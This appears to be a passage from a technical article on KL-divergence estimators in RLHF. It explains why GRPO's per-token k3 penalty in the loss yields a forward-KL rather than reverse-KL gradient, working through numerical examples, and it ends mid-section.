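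A language model's finite vocabulary and length limit keep the variance finite, but it can still be very large. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the original model on 512 prompts, with 4,000 samples for each. Averaged over prompts, single-sample estimates with k1 had a mean of 6.76 and a standard deviation of 0.16. With k3, the mean was 6.28 and the standard deviation 2.54. Fitting λ to a separate set of samples gave 6.76 and 0.16, the same as k1 alone. The largest values of r came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the fine-tuned model had almost stopped writing.

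Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability in computing r, but missing rare samples could explain at least part of it. The mean of k3 is 0.48 below that of k1, which implies an average r of about 0.52, similar to the values in Liu and colleagues' second and third runs.

### Tokens and whole responses

Amini and colleagues computed r for the whole response. It is the product of the token ratios, so it can be enormous for a long response. Training code can instead apply k3 to each token and add up the results. The sum is still an unbiased estimate of the sequence KL, since k3 is an unbiased estimate of the token KL after every prefix.

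This greatly affects the noise. For a response of ten tokens, each an independent choice between A and B with the probabilities of the original example, the sequence KL is 1.93. The standard deviation is 1.75 for k1 and 9.0 for k3 applied to the whole response, but only 0.62 for the sum of ten token-level k3 values. The GPT-2 result is therefore a poor guide to k3 in code that works token by token. A single token can still make the estimate noisy if the policy has almost stopped generating it and the reference has not, as when the policy gives B a probability of 0.01.

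### Conditions for an unbiased k3

k3 is unbiased only if r − 1 has a mean of zero, and this requires the policy to give some probability to every response that the reference can produce. k1 does not need this condition. In a counterexample from Liu and colleagues, the policy is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reference is uniform between 0 and 2. Every sample has r = 0.5. k1 is always log 2, or 0.693, which is the true KL. k3 is always log 2 − 0.5, or 0.193, so it has no noise at all and is wrong every time. (The match with the 0.193 of the running example is a coincidence.)

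A policy that never generates answer B gives the same two numbers. In general, the mean of r is the reference's total probability for the responses that the policy can generate, and k3 is on average too low by the amount this total falls short of 1. A softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so a language model formally meets the condition. But sampling only from the most probable tokens, a common option in text generation, violates it because the reference still gives the excluded tokens some probability.

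The samples must also come from the current policy. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* function, the result on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL. For the batch from section 1, which an older policy generated with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the average of k3 tends to 0.5 × 0.095 + 0.5 × 0.584 = 0.339, whereas the reverse KL is 0.193 and the forward KL is 0.223. This error is harder to notice than the one in k1, whose average over the same batch was negative and so obviously wrong, because 0.339 is a plausible divergence.

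Rounding causes a different problem when the policy and the reference are almost identical, as they are at the start of training. The terms of k3 then nearly cancel. For a log-ratio of 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, Amos found that the direct calculation gives zero instead of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. He recommends a series that avoids the subtraction:

k3 = ℓ²/2 − ℓ³/6 + ℓ⁴/24 − …

An error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ is harmless in a logged value, but the problem is more serious at lower precision. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, an r of 1.001 rounds to 1. Computing r − 1 − log r can then give about −0.001 instead of 0.0000005, even though this estimator should never be negative. Amos studied only the arithmetic, not its effect on training.

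### Measuring the penalty and training on it

Schulman compares how accurately each estimator measures the KL, which is the right criterion for charting the KL or for a rule that adjusts β. His post does not consider what happens when an optimiser differentiates the estimate, and he did not propose any of the three as a training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that practitioners often prefer k3 to k1 because of its lower variance, but Tang and Munos showed in 2025 that an accurate value does not guarantee a correct gradient.

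## GRPO moves the penalty into the loss, 2024

Schulman's k3 became a term in a training loss in February 2024, when DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no value function. GRPO computes k3 for each token and adds it to the loss instead of including a KL penalty in the reward.

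DeepSeek introduced GRPO mainly to remove the value function. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model normally scores only the last token, while the value function has to predict accurately at every token.

### Advantages from a group of responses

In place of learned predictions, GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of G responses, the reward model scores each one, and the advantage of response i is

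Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the response receives this advantage. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Lambert shows that without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage would be RLOO's multiplied by (G − 1)/G, so this division is the main difference between the two.

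DeepSeek also tried a version in which the reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The code normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward.

### The objective and its KL term

For each prompt, GRPO maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β (rᵢₜ − 1 − log rᵢₜ) }

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, ρᵢₜ is the importance ratio of token t, and ε sets the clipping range. The ratio rᵢₜ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's, so the last bracket is k3. The loss is the negative of this expression, so it adds β times k3 rather than subtracting it.

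The first term inside the braces is PPO's clipped objective with the group advantage. The penalty follows it, outside both the minimum and the clipping. The factor 1/|yᵢ| averages both terms over the tokens of the response, whereas PPO sums its penalties over the response.

The three-token response from the PPO example, with log-ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, shows what this does. DeepSeek set β to 0.04.

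| Token | Log-ratio | r = ref/π | k3 | β(r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.070 | −0.013 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.105 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.741 | 0.041 | −0.010 |

The mean of k3 is 0.039, so the response adds 0.04 × 0.039 = 0.0016 to the loss. With the same β, PPO would subtract 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 from the reward. Part of this gap is due to chance, since k1 and k3 agree only on average. The rest comes from taking a mean over tokens rather than a sum, and grows with response length. A β value from a PPO paper therefore can't be used unchanged in GRPO.

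The last column of the table contains what the optimiser actually uses. Differentiating k3 with respect to the policy's parameters gives (1 − r) times the token's score. An appendix to *DeepSeekMath* accordingly writes the GRPO gradient, for the first update on a fresh batch, as an average of

[Aᵢ + β(rᵢₜ − 1)] × score of token t

If the example response has an advantage of 1, its tokens' scores get weights of 0.987, 1.004 and 0.990. The penalty slightly lowers the weights of the first and third tokens, because the policy gives them more probability than the reference does, and slightly raises the weight of the second, because the policy gives it less.

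DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question, with up to 1,024 tokens each, and made one update per batch. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. These gains reflect the whole recipe, so they are not evidence about where the penalty should go.

### Keeping the penalty out of the advantages

*DeepSeekMath* says only that moving the penalty avoids "complicating the calculation" of the advantage. It doesn't specify the complication, but the division by the group's standard deviation is an obvious candidate.

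If GRPO had kept PPO's arrangement, it would have subtracted β times each response's log-ratio from its reward before normalising. The table applies this to two prompts with four responses each, using β = 0.04 and invented log-ratios that are the same for both prompts. The policy answers the first prompt correctly half the time and the second every time.

| Log-ratio of the response | R, first prompt | Advantage, first prompt | R, second prompt | Advantage, second prompt |
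|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.08 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.91 | 1 | 1.34 |

For the first prompt, the penalised rewards have a standard deviation of 0.482. Dividing by it raises the weight of the penalty from 0.04 to 0.083. The advantages still mostly reflect which answers are correct.

For the second prompt, only the penalties vary. The standard deviation is 0.045, and dividing by it raises the penalty's weight to 0.89, almost 11 times its weight for the first prompt. One correct answer gets an advantage of −1.34, lower than that of either wrong answer to the first prompt. Reducing β to 0.001 would leave the second prompt's advantages unchanged, because the penalties and their standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

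With the penalty in the loss, the second prompt's rewards are all equal and its advantages are zero. Only the penalty affects the update, with its intended weight of 0.04. The advantage formula gives 0/0 when the rewards are equal, so training code adds a small constant to the standard deviation. *AutoRule* (2025), a paper on rule-based rewards, reports that this constant is 10⁻⁹ in the OpenRLHF library.

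This problem can affect existing algorithms. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the REINFORCE++ algorithm keeps the token-level penalty in the reward and then normalises the penalised rewards within each group. Exact ties in score are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. They are less likely with a reward model like DeepSeek's, but a group with nearly equal scores would cause a milder form of the problem.

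GRPO does not preserve the balance between reward and penalty either. The code divides R by the group's standard deviation σ but not the penalty, so the effective coefficient is βσ, as with any reward normalised this way. The coefficient is 0.02 when half the answers are correct (σ = 0.5) and 0.005 when only one of 64 is correct (σ = 0.124). The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts where the responses rarely differ in score. Putting the penalty in the reward before normalising would preserve the balance within each prompt, but would produce the inflated updates shown in the table. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Lambert describes, avoids both effects by omitting the division.

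### Outside the clipping

PPO's clipping removes a token's gradient once earlier updates have moved its probability far enough in the direction indicated by its advantage. For example, this happens to a token with a positive advantage and an importance ratio of 1.3 when the upper limit is 1.2. In PPO, the KL penalty is part of the advantage, so clipping removes both the penalty and the reward from that token's update. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate loss term, so clipping removes only the reward. The penalty still pulls the token's probability towards the reference model's, which is useful if earlier updates moved it too far.

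Because the penalty is outside this part of the objective, it is also not multiplied by the importance ratio, which PPO applies to both the reward and the penalty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify this omission as an error when the samples come from an older policy.

Neither difference affected DeepSeek's first GRPO model. It was trained with a single update per batch, so every importance ratio was 1 and there was nothing to clip or correct. The differences matter when the code makes several updates after each round of sampling, even if it uses each response only once, as in DeepSeek's next well-known use of GRPO.

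### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of the design

DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, together with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for both, one-fortieth of the earlier value. For each question, the policy generated 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit that DeepSeek later doubled for R1-Zero. DeepSeek split 8,192 responses into 16 mini-batches and used each once, so the policy had already taken 15 steps before the last mini-batch. Clipping still had little effect in R1's training because DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows a ratio of up to 11.

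DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves between replacements, but no longer ties it to the original model.

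The same paper gives another reason for putting the KL penalty in the loss. PPO penalises the cumulative KL over a response, which "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and so keep responses from growing. Long responses were essential to DeepSeek's results because R1-Zero learned to solve harder problems by reasoning for longer.

A rough calculation suggests when the penalty's dependence on length would matter. If each token contributes 0.001 nats on average, a response of 1,000 tokens accumulates 1 nat and one of 30,000 tokens accumulates 30. With β = 0.04, the penalties are 0.04 and 1.2, so the longer response loses more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. With β = 0.001, they are 0.001 and 0.03, which would discourage long responses much less. This dependence comes from the objective rather than from a defect in PPO. The sequence KL is a sum over tokens, so an objective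 that contains it penalizes a long response more than a short one with the same divergence per token. A designer may not want that, but removing it changes the objective.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on the MATH task, using a 16-billion-parameter model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the KL penalty is placed, because the two algorithms also calculate advantages differently. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 in its advantage estimates and came close to it with λ = 1. The large effect of λ suggests that the difference in advantage calculation accounts for much of the gap.

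R1's success made GRPO a standard method. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace its use from *DeepSeekMath* through R1, and a *Nature* paper on R1, to other open models such as Qwen2.5. GRPO's KL term also entered shared code. *AutoRule* gives OpenRLHF's formulas as the log-ratio for PPO and k3 for GRPO. Lambert presents putting the KL penalty in the loss as the standard implementation of GRPO, but notes that other versions exist. *A Comedy of Estimators* also credits GRPO with making this placement popular, and adds that incorrect gradient estimators have spread to widely used public libraries.

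Some researchers who adopted GRPO dropped its KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with software tools, also omits it. Other papers, such as *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (September 2026), keep the per-token KL term where GRPO put it in 2024, inside the average over the response.

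*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which GRPO needed the KL term. The models were trained from scratch with a sparse reward at the end. With β = 0, GRPO collapsed and its error rose during training, while with β = 0.04 it was stable. These experiments had no separate reference model, so the penalty measured the distance from the policy that had generated the batch. It limited the change per batch, as PPO's clipping does, so the result is weak evidence for a penalty towards a fixed reference.

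### From estimate to loss

*DeepSeekMath* cites Schulman's post for k3 and calls k3 an unbiased estimator. This is correct for the value of k3 when it is averaged over the policy's own samples.

The optimiser uses only the estimate's derivative, which is the sampled answer's score multiplied by 1 − r. In the two-answer example, with the policy at 0.8 and 0.2, this factor is 0.375 for A and −1.5 for B. PPO's penalty multiplies the same scores by the log-ratios, 0.470 and −0.916. Both sets of weights push the policy back towards the reference, but with different strengths for each answer. GRPO's design relies on the assumption that a good estimate of the divergence makes a good loss, which Tang and Munos, among others, tested in 2025.

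## What each choice optimises: the gradient analyses of 2025

Three papers in 2025 analysed the gradient that each estimator produces when it is optimised. Tang and Munos published theirs in June, Liu and colleagues published theirs in October, and *A Comedy of Estimators* appeared in December. All three conclude that GRPO's KL term does not have the gradient of the reverse KL, but they describe the term's actual gradient in different ways.

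The argument is easiest to follow when a whole response counts as a single choice and the samples come from the current policy, as in the two-answer example. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The true gradient of the reverse KL with respect to θ, the logit of A, is 0.222.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let f(y) be any estimate of the divergence from a sampled response y. It depends on the policy's parameters because π(y) appears in its formula. The mean of the estimate is Σ π(y) f(y), and the product rule gives

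∇E[f] = Σ π(y) ∇f(y) + Σ ∇π(y) f(y) = E[∇f(y)] + E[f(y) × score]

The first term, which Tang and Munos call the path-wise derivative, measures how the estimate for each response changes while the sampling probabilities stay fixed. The second, which they call the score-function derivative, keeps the estimates fixed and measures the effect of changes in how often the policy generates each response.

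A penalty in the loss keeps only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not account for the sampling, while a penalty in the reward keeps only the second.

Take k3 as an example. Its derivative is (1 − r) × score, which is 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075 for A and −1.5 × (−0.8) = 1.2 for B. The two placements therefore give

in loss: 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.300

in reward: 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.584 × (−0.8) = −0.078

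The sum is 0.222, the true gradient, but neither part equals it. The same calculation for all three estimators gives this table:

| | In loss | In reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | **0.222** | 0.222 |
| k2 | **0.222** | −0.049 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.300 | −0.078 | 0.222 |

A positive entry means the penalty lowers θ and moves the policy back towards the reference, while a negative entry means it pushes the policy further away. Only the two entries in bold match the gradient of the reverse KL. The last column gives the gradient of the estimator's mean, which is correct for k1 and k3 because their values are unbiased.

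*A Comedy of Estimators* points out that on-policy code can recover the correct gradient by using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss. For k3, the weights on the score add up to k3 + (1 − r) = −log r. This is the log-ratio, so for a single choice each sample gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward. The method needs an unbiased estimator. k2 is biased, and using it in both positions gives 0.172.

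### k1 in loss restrains nothing

The reference does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the derivative of k1 is the score. The score has mean zero, so k1 in loss has no effect on average. A different reference would change the value of the loss but not any of the updates.

This does not show up in the training logs, because k1's value is still an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. If the policy drifts from 0.8 to 0.99, the logged KL rises from 0.193 to 0.637, and the loss includes β times that. An engineer would see a plausibly sized penalty growing as the policy moves, and could easily conclude that the optimiser was trading it off against the reward.

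What the term really does is shift the baseline. For a sampled response, the gradient of the loss is

−R × score + β × score = −(R − β) × score

so adding β × k1 to the loss is the same as subtracting the constant β from every reward. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as extra noise in the gradient, which is right if the code already subtracts a good baseline. If it subtracts none, the constant could even help. A baseline of 0.2 removed all the noise from the reward gradient in section 1, and k1 in loss with β = 0.2 would do the same. In neither case does the policy feel any pull towards the reference.

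### k2 in loss gives the reverse-KL gradient

The gradient of half the squared log-ratio is the log-ratio times the score, which is the same term that PPO's penalty contributes. Tang and Munos published this result in June 2025. In October, Liu and colleagues stated it as a theorem that k1 in reward and k2 in loss are equivalent.

k2 is the only biased estimator of the three, but it has the right gradient when used in the loss. In the table, the gradient of k2's mean is 0.172, which is wrong because it includes a term of −0.049. Automatic differentiation drops that term.

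Tang and Munos suggest that the squared log-ratio may be the only loss with this property. This is easy to confirm for losses that are functions of the log-ratio ℓ alone. The gradient of such a loss g(ℓ) is g′(ℓ) × score. For its average to match the gradient of the reverse KL for every policy and reference, g′(ℓ) must equal ℓ plus a constant, because only a constant multiple of the score always averages to zero. Integrating gives ½ℓ² plus a multiple of ℓ, which is k2 plus a multiple of k1, and the k1 term contributes nothing to the average gradient.

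Liu and colleagues call k1 in reward and k2 in loss interchangeable for on-policy training. This is true of the penalty's own gradient, but normally only a penalty in the reward goes through the same baseline, normalisation and clipping as R. Tang and Munos tried using the mean log-ratio of the other samples in the batch as a baseline, subtracting it from each sample's log-ratio, and found that this reduced the gradient's error only marginally. In the two-answer example, subtracting the mean log-ratio of 0.193 increases the standard deviation of the gradient from 0.26 to 0.33.

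### k3 in loss gives the forward-KL gradient

The in-loss gradient of k3 is the mean of (1 − r) × score. The 1 contributes nothing, because the mean score is zero. In the other term, r = ref/π cancels the sampling probability:

E[(1 − r) × score] = −Σ π(y) × [ref(y)/π(y)] × ∇log π(y) = −Σ ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(ref, π)

The last step follows because the forward KL is Σ ref(y) log ref(y) − Σ ref(y) log π(y), and only its second sum depends on the policy. In the example this gradient is π(A) − ref(A) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.300.

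For a single choice, GRPO's penalty therefore pulls the policy towards the reference in the same way as supervised training on responses sampled from the reference. Zhang and colleagues note this link between the forward KL and maximum-likelihood training. The ratio r reweights the policy's own samples to stand in for samples from the reference.

Liu and colleagues describe k3 in loss differently, as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty. The correct weight on the score is −log r, and for r close to 1 this is approximately 1 − r. The two descriptions are compatible. The forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the distributions are close, and the difference between the two weights is

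−log r − (1 − r) = r − 1 − log r = k3

so the error in the weight is k3 itself. It is negligible near the reference and grows as the policy moves away:

| Policy's probability of A | Reverse-KL gradient | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0497 | 0.0500 |
| 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.490 |

k3's low noise as an estimate does not carry over to its gradient either. At a policy of 0.8, the gradient of k3 in loss has a standard deviation of 0.45 around a mean of 0.300, compared with 0.26 around 0.222 for k2 in loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this noise to the weight 1 − r, whose variance is the chi-square divergence that also makes the value of k3 unstable.

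### k2 and k3 in reward can push the policy away

For two answers, the in-reward gradient simplifies to

E[f × score] = π(A) × π(B) × [f(A) − f(B)]

A penalty in the reward therefore lowers the probability of A only if A's penalty is larger than B's. The k1 estimator correctly penalises A, by 0.470, and gives B a bonus of 0.916 because the policy generates B too rarely.

k2 and k3 are never negative, so they cannot give a bonus. They penalise both answers, and they penalise B more (0.420 against 0.110 for k2, and 0.584 against 0.095 for k3) because its probability has changed by a larger factor. Each time the policy generates the answer it has been neglecting, the penalty makes that answer less likely still.

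The two-part gradient reveals what k3 in reward optimises. Both parts together give the gradient of the reverse KL, and the in-loss part is the gradient of the forward KL, so the in-reward part must be

∇KL(π, ref) − ∇KL(ref, π)

In the example this is 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078. The code penalises the reverse KL minus the forward KL, so it rewards forward KL. As the policy's probability of B approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit while the reverse KL levels off, so the total reward can always increase and no optimal policy exists. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that training runs with k3 in the reward collapsed.

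The penalty can also move the policy towards the reference. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.5, the gradient from k3 in reward is −0.149, which raises A's probability and brings the policy closer. The gradient is zero at 0.9 but has the same sign on both sides, so if sampling noise carries the policy to 0.95, the penalty raises it further.

### Responses far from the reference

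The weights log(π/ref) and 1 − ref/π differ most for responses whose probability has changed by a large factor.

| π/ref | log(π/ref): k1 in reward, k2 in loss | 1 − ref/π: k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1/10 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 1/1,000 | −6.9 | −999 |

At the top of the table, the policy favours a response that the reference rarely gives. The correct weight keeps growing with the ratio, but the weight from k3 in loss never exceeds 1. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter late in training, when the policy gives the responses it favours much higher probabilities than the reference does and the constraint on them has stopped tightening.

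When the policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference still gives, the weight from k3 in loss grows in proportion to ref/π, and Liu and colleagues warn of "explosive updates". If the policy gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, a sampled B contributes 48.5 to the gradient under k3 in loss and 3.9 under k2 in loss. B turns up about once in a hundred samples, but those samples supply 99% of the average pull of 0.490 under k3 in loss. A batch without B gives a pull of only 0.005.

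The average may also overstate how strongly the penalty acts in practice. Training code often limits the size of each update. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cap the gradient norm at 1.0. Such a cap removes most of a very large contribution from a rare sample but leaves the many small contributions unchanged.

When stability matters most, Liu and colleagues suggest considering a penalty with a bounded weight, such as the one used for the language model MiniMax-01. This penalty multiplies the score by π − ref, the difference in probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. They show that this is the gradient of half the squared difference between the two distributions, summed over all responses. In the example, the weights are 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, and the gradient is 0.096. The bound prevents the very large updates, but the penalty shares the other weakness of k3 in loss, because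 the weight cannot exceed 1 even on a response to which the reference gives almost no probability.

### Two different optimal policies

A penalty with a different gradient leads to a different policy at the end of training. With the reverse KL, the optimal policy is proportional to ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β). With the forward KL, Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is always larger than the highest reward, and a simple numerical search can find it. A low reward reduces a response's probability exponentially under the reverse KL, but only in inverse proportion to λ − R(y) under the forward KL.

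Suppose that A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 0.1. Under the reverse KL, A is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as B, so B has a probability of about 0.005%. Under the forward KL, λ is 1.0525, so A has a probability of 0.05/0.0525 = 0.952 and B has 0.05/1.0525 = 0.048, roughly a thousand times its probability under the reverse KL.

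On this evidence the forward KL looks like the more conservative penalty, but the comparison can also go the other way. Suppose that one response exploits a flaw in the reward function. It earns 1, every other response earns 0, and the reference gives it a probability of one in a million. With β still at 0.1, the two penalties lead to these probabilities:

| | Reference | Optimum, reverse KL | Optimum, forward KL |
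|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B, which earns 0 while A earns 1 | 50% | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| Rare exploit, which earns 1 while all else earns 0 | 0.0001% | 2.2% | 90% |

The forward KL barely restrains the exploit because its weight on the score cannot exceed 1. At the optimum, a response's reward exceeds the policy's average reward by β(1 − ref/π), which is at most β. The exploit therefore gains probability until the average reward reaches about 0.9. The reverse KL's weight, by contrast, keeps growing with the factor by which the exploit's probability has increased.

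Tuning β can't make the two penalties give the same results in both cases. A forward KL would need β ≈ 0.98 to hold the exploit at 2.2%, but with that β, A would reach only 71% in the first case. The example assumes that training reaches the optimum, which requires the policy to sample the exploit. At a probability of one in a million, this could take a long time, though a real reward function may have many exploits that are easier to find.

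If the penalty is meant to guard against flaws in the reward, the second row is more relevant, and it supports using the reverse KL. Someone who mainly wants to stop the policy from losing alternative answers has a reason to prefer the forward KL.

### Optimisation with 100 options

Tang and Munos checked these conclusions on the 100-option problem they had used to compare the estimators' values, and included the exact gradient as a baseline. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with four samples per update by default.

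First they measured the error of each gradient estimate as the number of samples grew. The error kept falling for the log-ratio times the score but levelled off for k1 in loss and k3 in loss, as it does for biased estimates.

Next they started the policy away from the reference and minimised the KL alone, with no reward. The log-ratio times the score reduced the KL. k3 in loss also reduced it, but more slowly. The reduction fits the theory, because the forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, at π = ref. With k1 in loss, the KL increased. Tang and Munos attributed this to updates that average to zero and let the parameters drift at random.

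The third experiment added a random reward for each option and started the policy at the reference. All the runs estimated the reward part of the gradient the same way, so only the penalty differed. With the correct gradient, the policy approached the optimum for the reverse KL, and it settled closer to that optimum with 16 samples per update than with 4, and closer still with 64. Neither k1 in loss nor k3 in loss brought the policy any closer to the optimum than the reference was.

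More samples brought k3 in loss steadily closer to the forward-KL optimum given by the formula above, but did not help it reach the reverse-KL optimum. This is the most direct evidence for the forward-KL interpretation, because noise alone would not lead the policy to the forward-KL optimum.

### Bug or design

Tang and Munos regard k3 in loss as a bug. They call its regularising effect "completely incidental", and support this with the control variate from Schulman's post. The estimate k1 + λ(r − 1), where λ is now the multiplier of the control variate, has the correct mean for every λ. Its derivative is (1 − λr) × score, which averages to

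λ ∇KL(ref, π)

When the penalty is a loss term, its strength therefore depends on λ, which is supposed to affect only the noise in the KL estimate. In the example, λ = 0 gives k1 and no gradient, λ = 1 gives k3 and a gradient of 0.300, and λ = 2 doubles that gradient to 0.600. With λ = −1, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference, although the logged values are still unbiased estimates of the KL.

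In this example, the gradient in loss is correct at λ = 0.739, where it equals 0.739 × 0.300 = 0.222. This λ removes all noise from the estimate's value (section 3). An estimate without noise is the same number for every response, so its in-reward part is zero and its in-loss part must be the whole gradient. With more than two answers, some noise normally remains and the gradient in loss is no longer exactly correct.

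The alternative view is that the forward KL is a legitimate regulariser in its own right. Tang and Munos contrast their position with that of Zhang and colleagues, who they say had noted the same forward-KL effect while surveying possible designs. Zhang and colleagues do treat the direction of the KL as a design choice, and they derive losses for both directions with the previous iteration's policy as the reference. In their mathematical reasoning runs, neither direction did best on every benchmark.

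Their paper does not, however, present GRPO's penalty as a deliberate forward KL. It identifies k3 with the unnormalised reverse KL, a generalisation for distributions whose total may not be 1:

Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ref(y)] + Σ [ref(y) − π(y)]

For ordinary probabilities the second sum is zero, so this is the reverse KL again, and k3 is its single-sample estimate. This describes the value of k3 but does not determine the gradient that automatic differentiation computes from it. Zhang and colleagues object that GRPO does not multiply k3 by an importance ratio. On fresh samples the ratio equals 1, but its derivative is the score, so differentiating the product adds the missing k3 × score term and gives the reverse-KL gradient.

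In GRPO as DeepSeek published it, k3 in the loss is better described as a bug. *DeepSeekMath* presents k3 as an estimate of the reverse KL, but the resulting update follows a different gradient. The bug is mild close to the reference, where the two gradients nearly coincide, and even further away the update still pulls the policy in the right direction. A researcher who wants a forward KL can choose k3 in the loss on purpose, at least when the policy makes a single choice. For responses of many tokens, Tang and Munos show that the match with the forward KL holds only token by token.

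### k3+: the value of k3 with the gradient of k2

Since the value and the gradient of a loss can come from different formulas, code can use k3 for one and k2 for the other. The construction known as k3+ does this with the detach operation:

k3+ = k2 − detach(k2) + detach(k3)

The first two terms cancel in value, which leaves k3. Only the first term has a derivative, so the gradient is that of k2.

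| | A | B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of k3+ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| Gradient of k3+ | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| Gradient of k3, for comparison | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.300 |

k3+ gives unbiased estimates of both the reverse KL and its gradient. The policy updates are identical to those from k2 in the loss, including their noise, so the only benefit is that the logged KL avoids k2's bias. Training on k2 and logging k3 separately would have the same effect.

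## Whole responses: missing future terms and length normalisation

The gradients derived so far for k2 and k3 treat a response as a single choice, but training code usually computes an estimate for every token, adds the estimates up and differentiates the sum. If the prefixes come from the policy's own responses, the token KLs add up to the sequence KL on average, but summing their gradients does not give the sequence KL's gradient, because each token also affects which prefixes follow.

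### A token changes what comes after it

Suppose the policy and the reference both give A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.5 as the first token. They also agree on the second token after B, but after A the token KL for the second token is 1. The sequence KL is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. As before, θ is the logit of A, and here it affects only the first token.

Raising θ raises the probability of A at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and choosing A leads to a KL of 1 at the second token, so the true gradient is 0.25. A token-level loss gives a gradient of 0, because k2 and k3 have no gradient at the first token, where the log-ratio is zero, and the second token's loss does not depend on θ. This loss can pull the second token's distribution towards the reference after A, but it cannot make the policy choose A less often.

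Tang and Munos split the full gradient into these two effects. With ℓₜ for the log-ratio of token t and sₜ for its score,

∇KL(π, ref) = E[ Σₜ sₜℓₜ ] + E[ Σₜ sₜ (ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ]

The first term is the average of the token KLs' own gradients, and a token-level loss provides at most this term. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the same split in terms of weights. The sequence KL gradient multiplies each token's score by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, while the token KL gradient uses only the token's own log-ratio. Computing each token KL exactly over the vocabulary removes noise from the first term but does not add the missing second term.

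The omission changes where training ends. In the example, suppose that responses starting with A earn β more reward on average than those starting with B, which exactly offsets their extra KL. The correct objective then leaves the probability of A at 0.5. Under a token-level loss, only the first token's own KL counteracts the reward difference. If the second-token distributions stay fixed, the reward and KL gradients cancel at θ = 1, where A has probability 0.73. The sequence KL is then 0.84, compared with 0.5 under the correct objective.

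When k3 is used in the loss, its gradient also fails to match that of the forward KL over whole responses. Each token's average gradient is that of the forward token KL, but the prefixes come from the policy. In a forward sequence KL they would come from the reference, because a sequence KL always takes its prefixes from its first distribution (*Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, 2026). Tang and Munos conclude that summed token-level k3 does not give even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. A designer can still define an objective at the token level and choose the divergence and the source of prefixes separately, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* does, but β then no longer weights a sequence KL.

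### Three estimators of the full gradient

Tang and Munos start from the single-choice formula, log-ratio times score, and apply it to the whole response. Both factors are sums over tokens, which gives the whole-response estimator:

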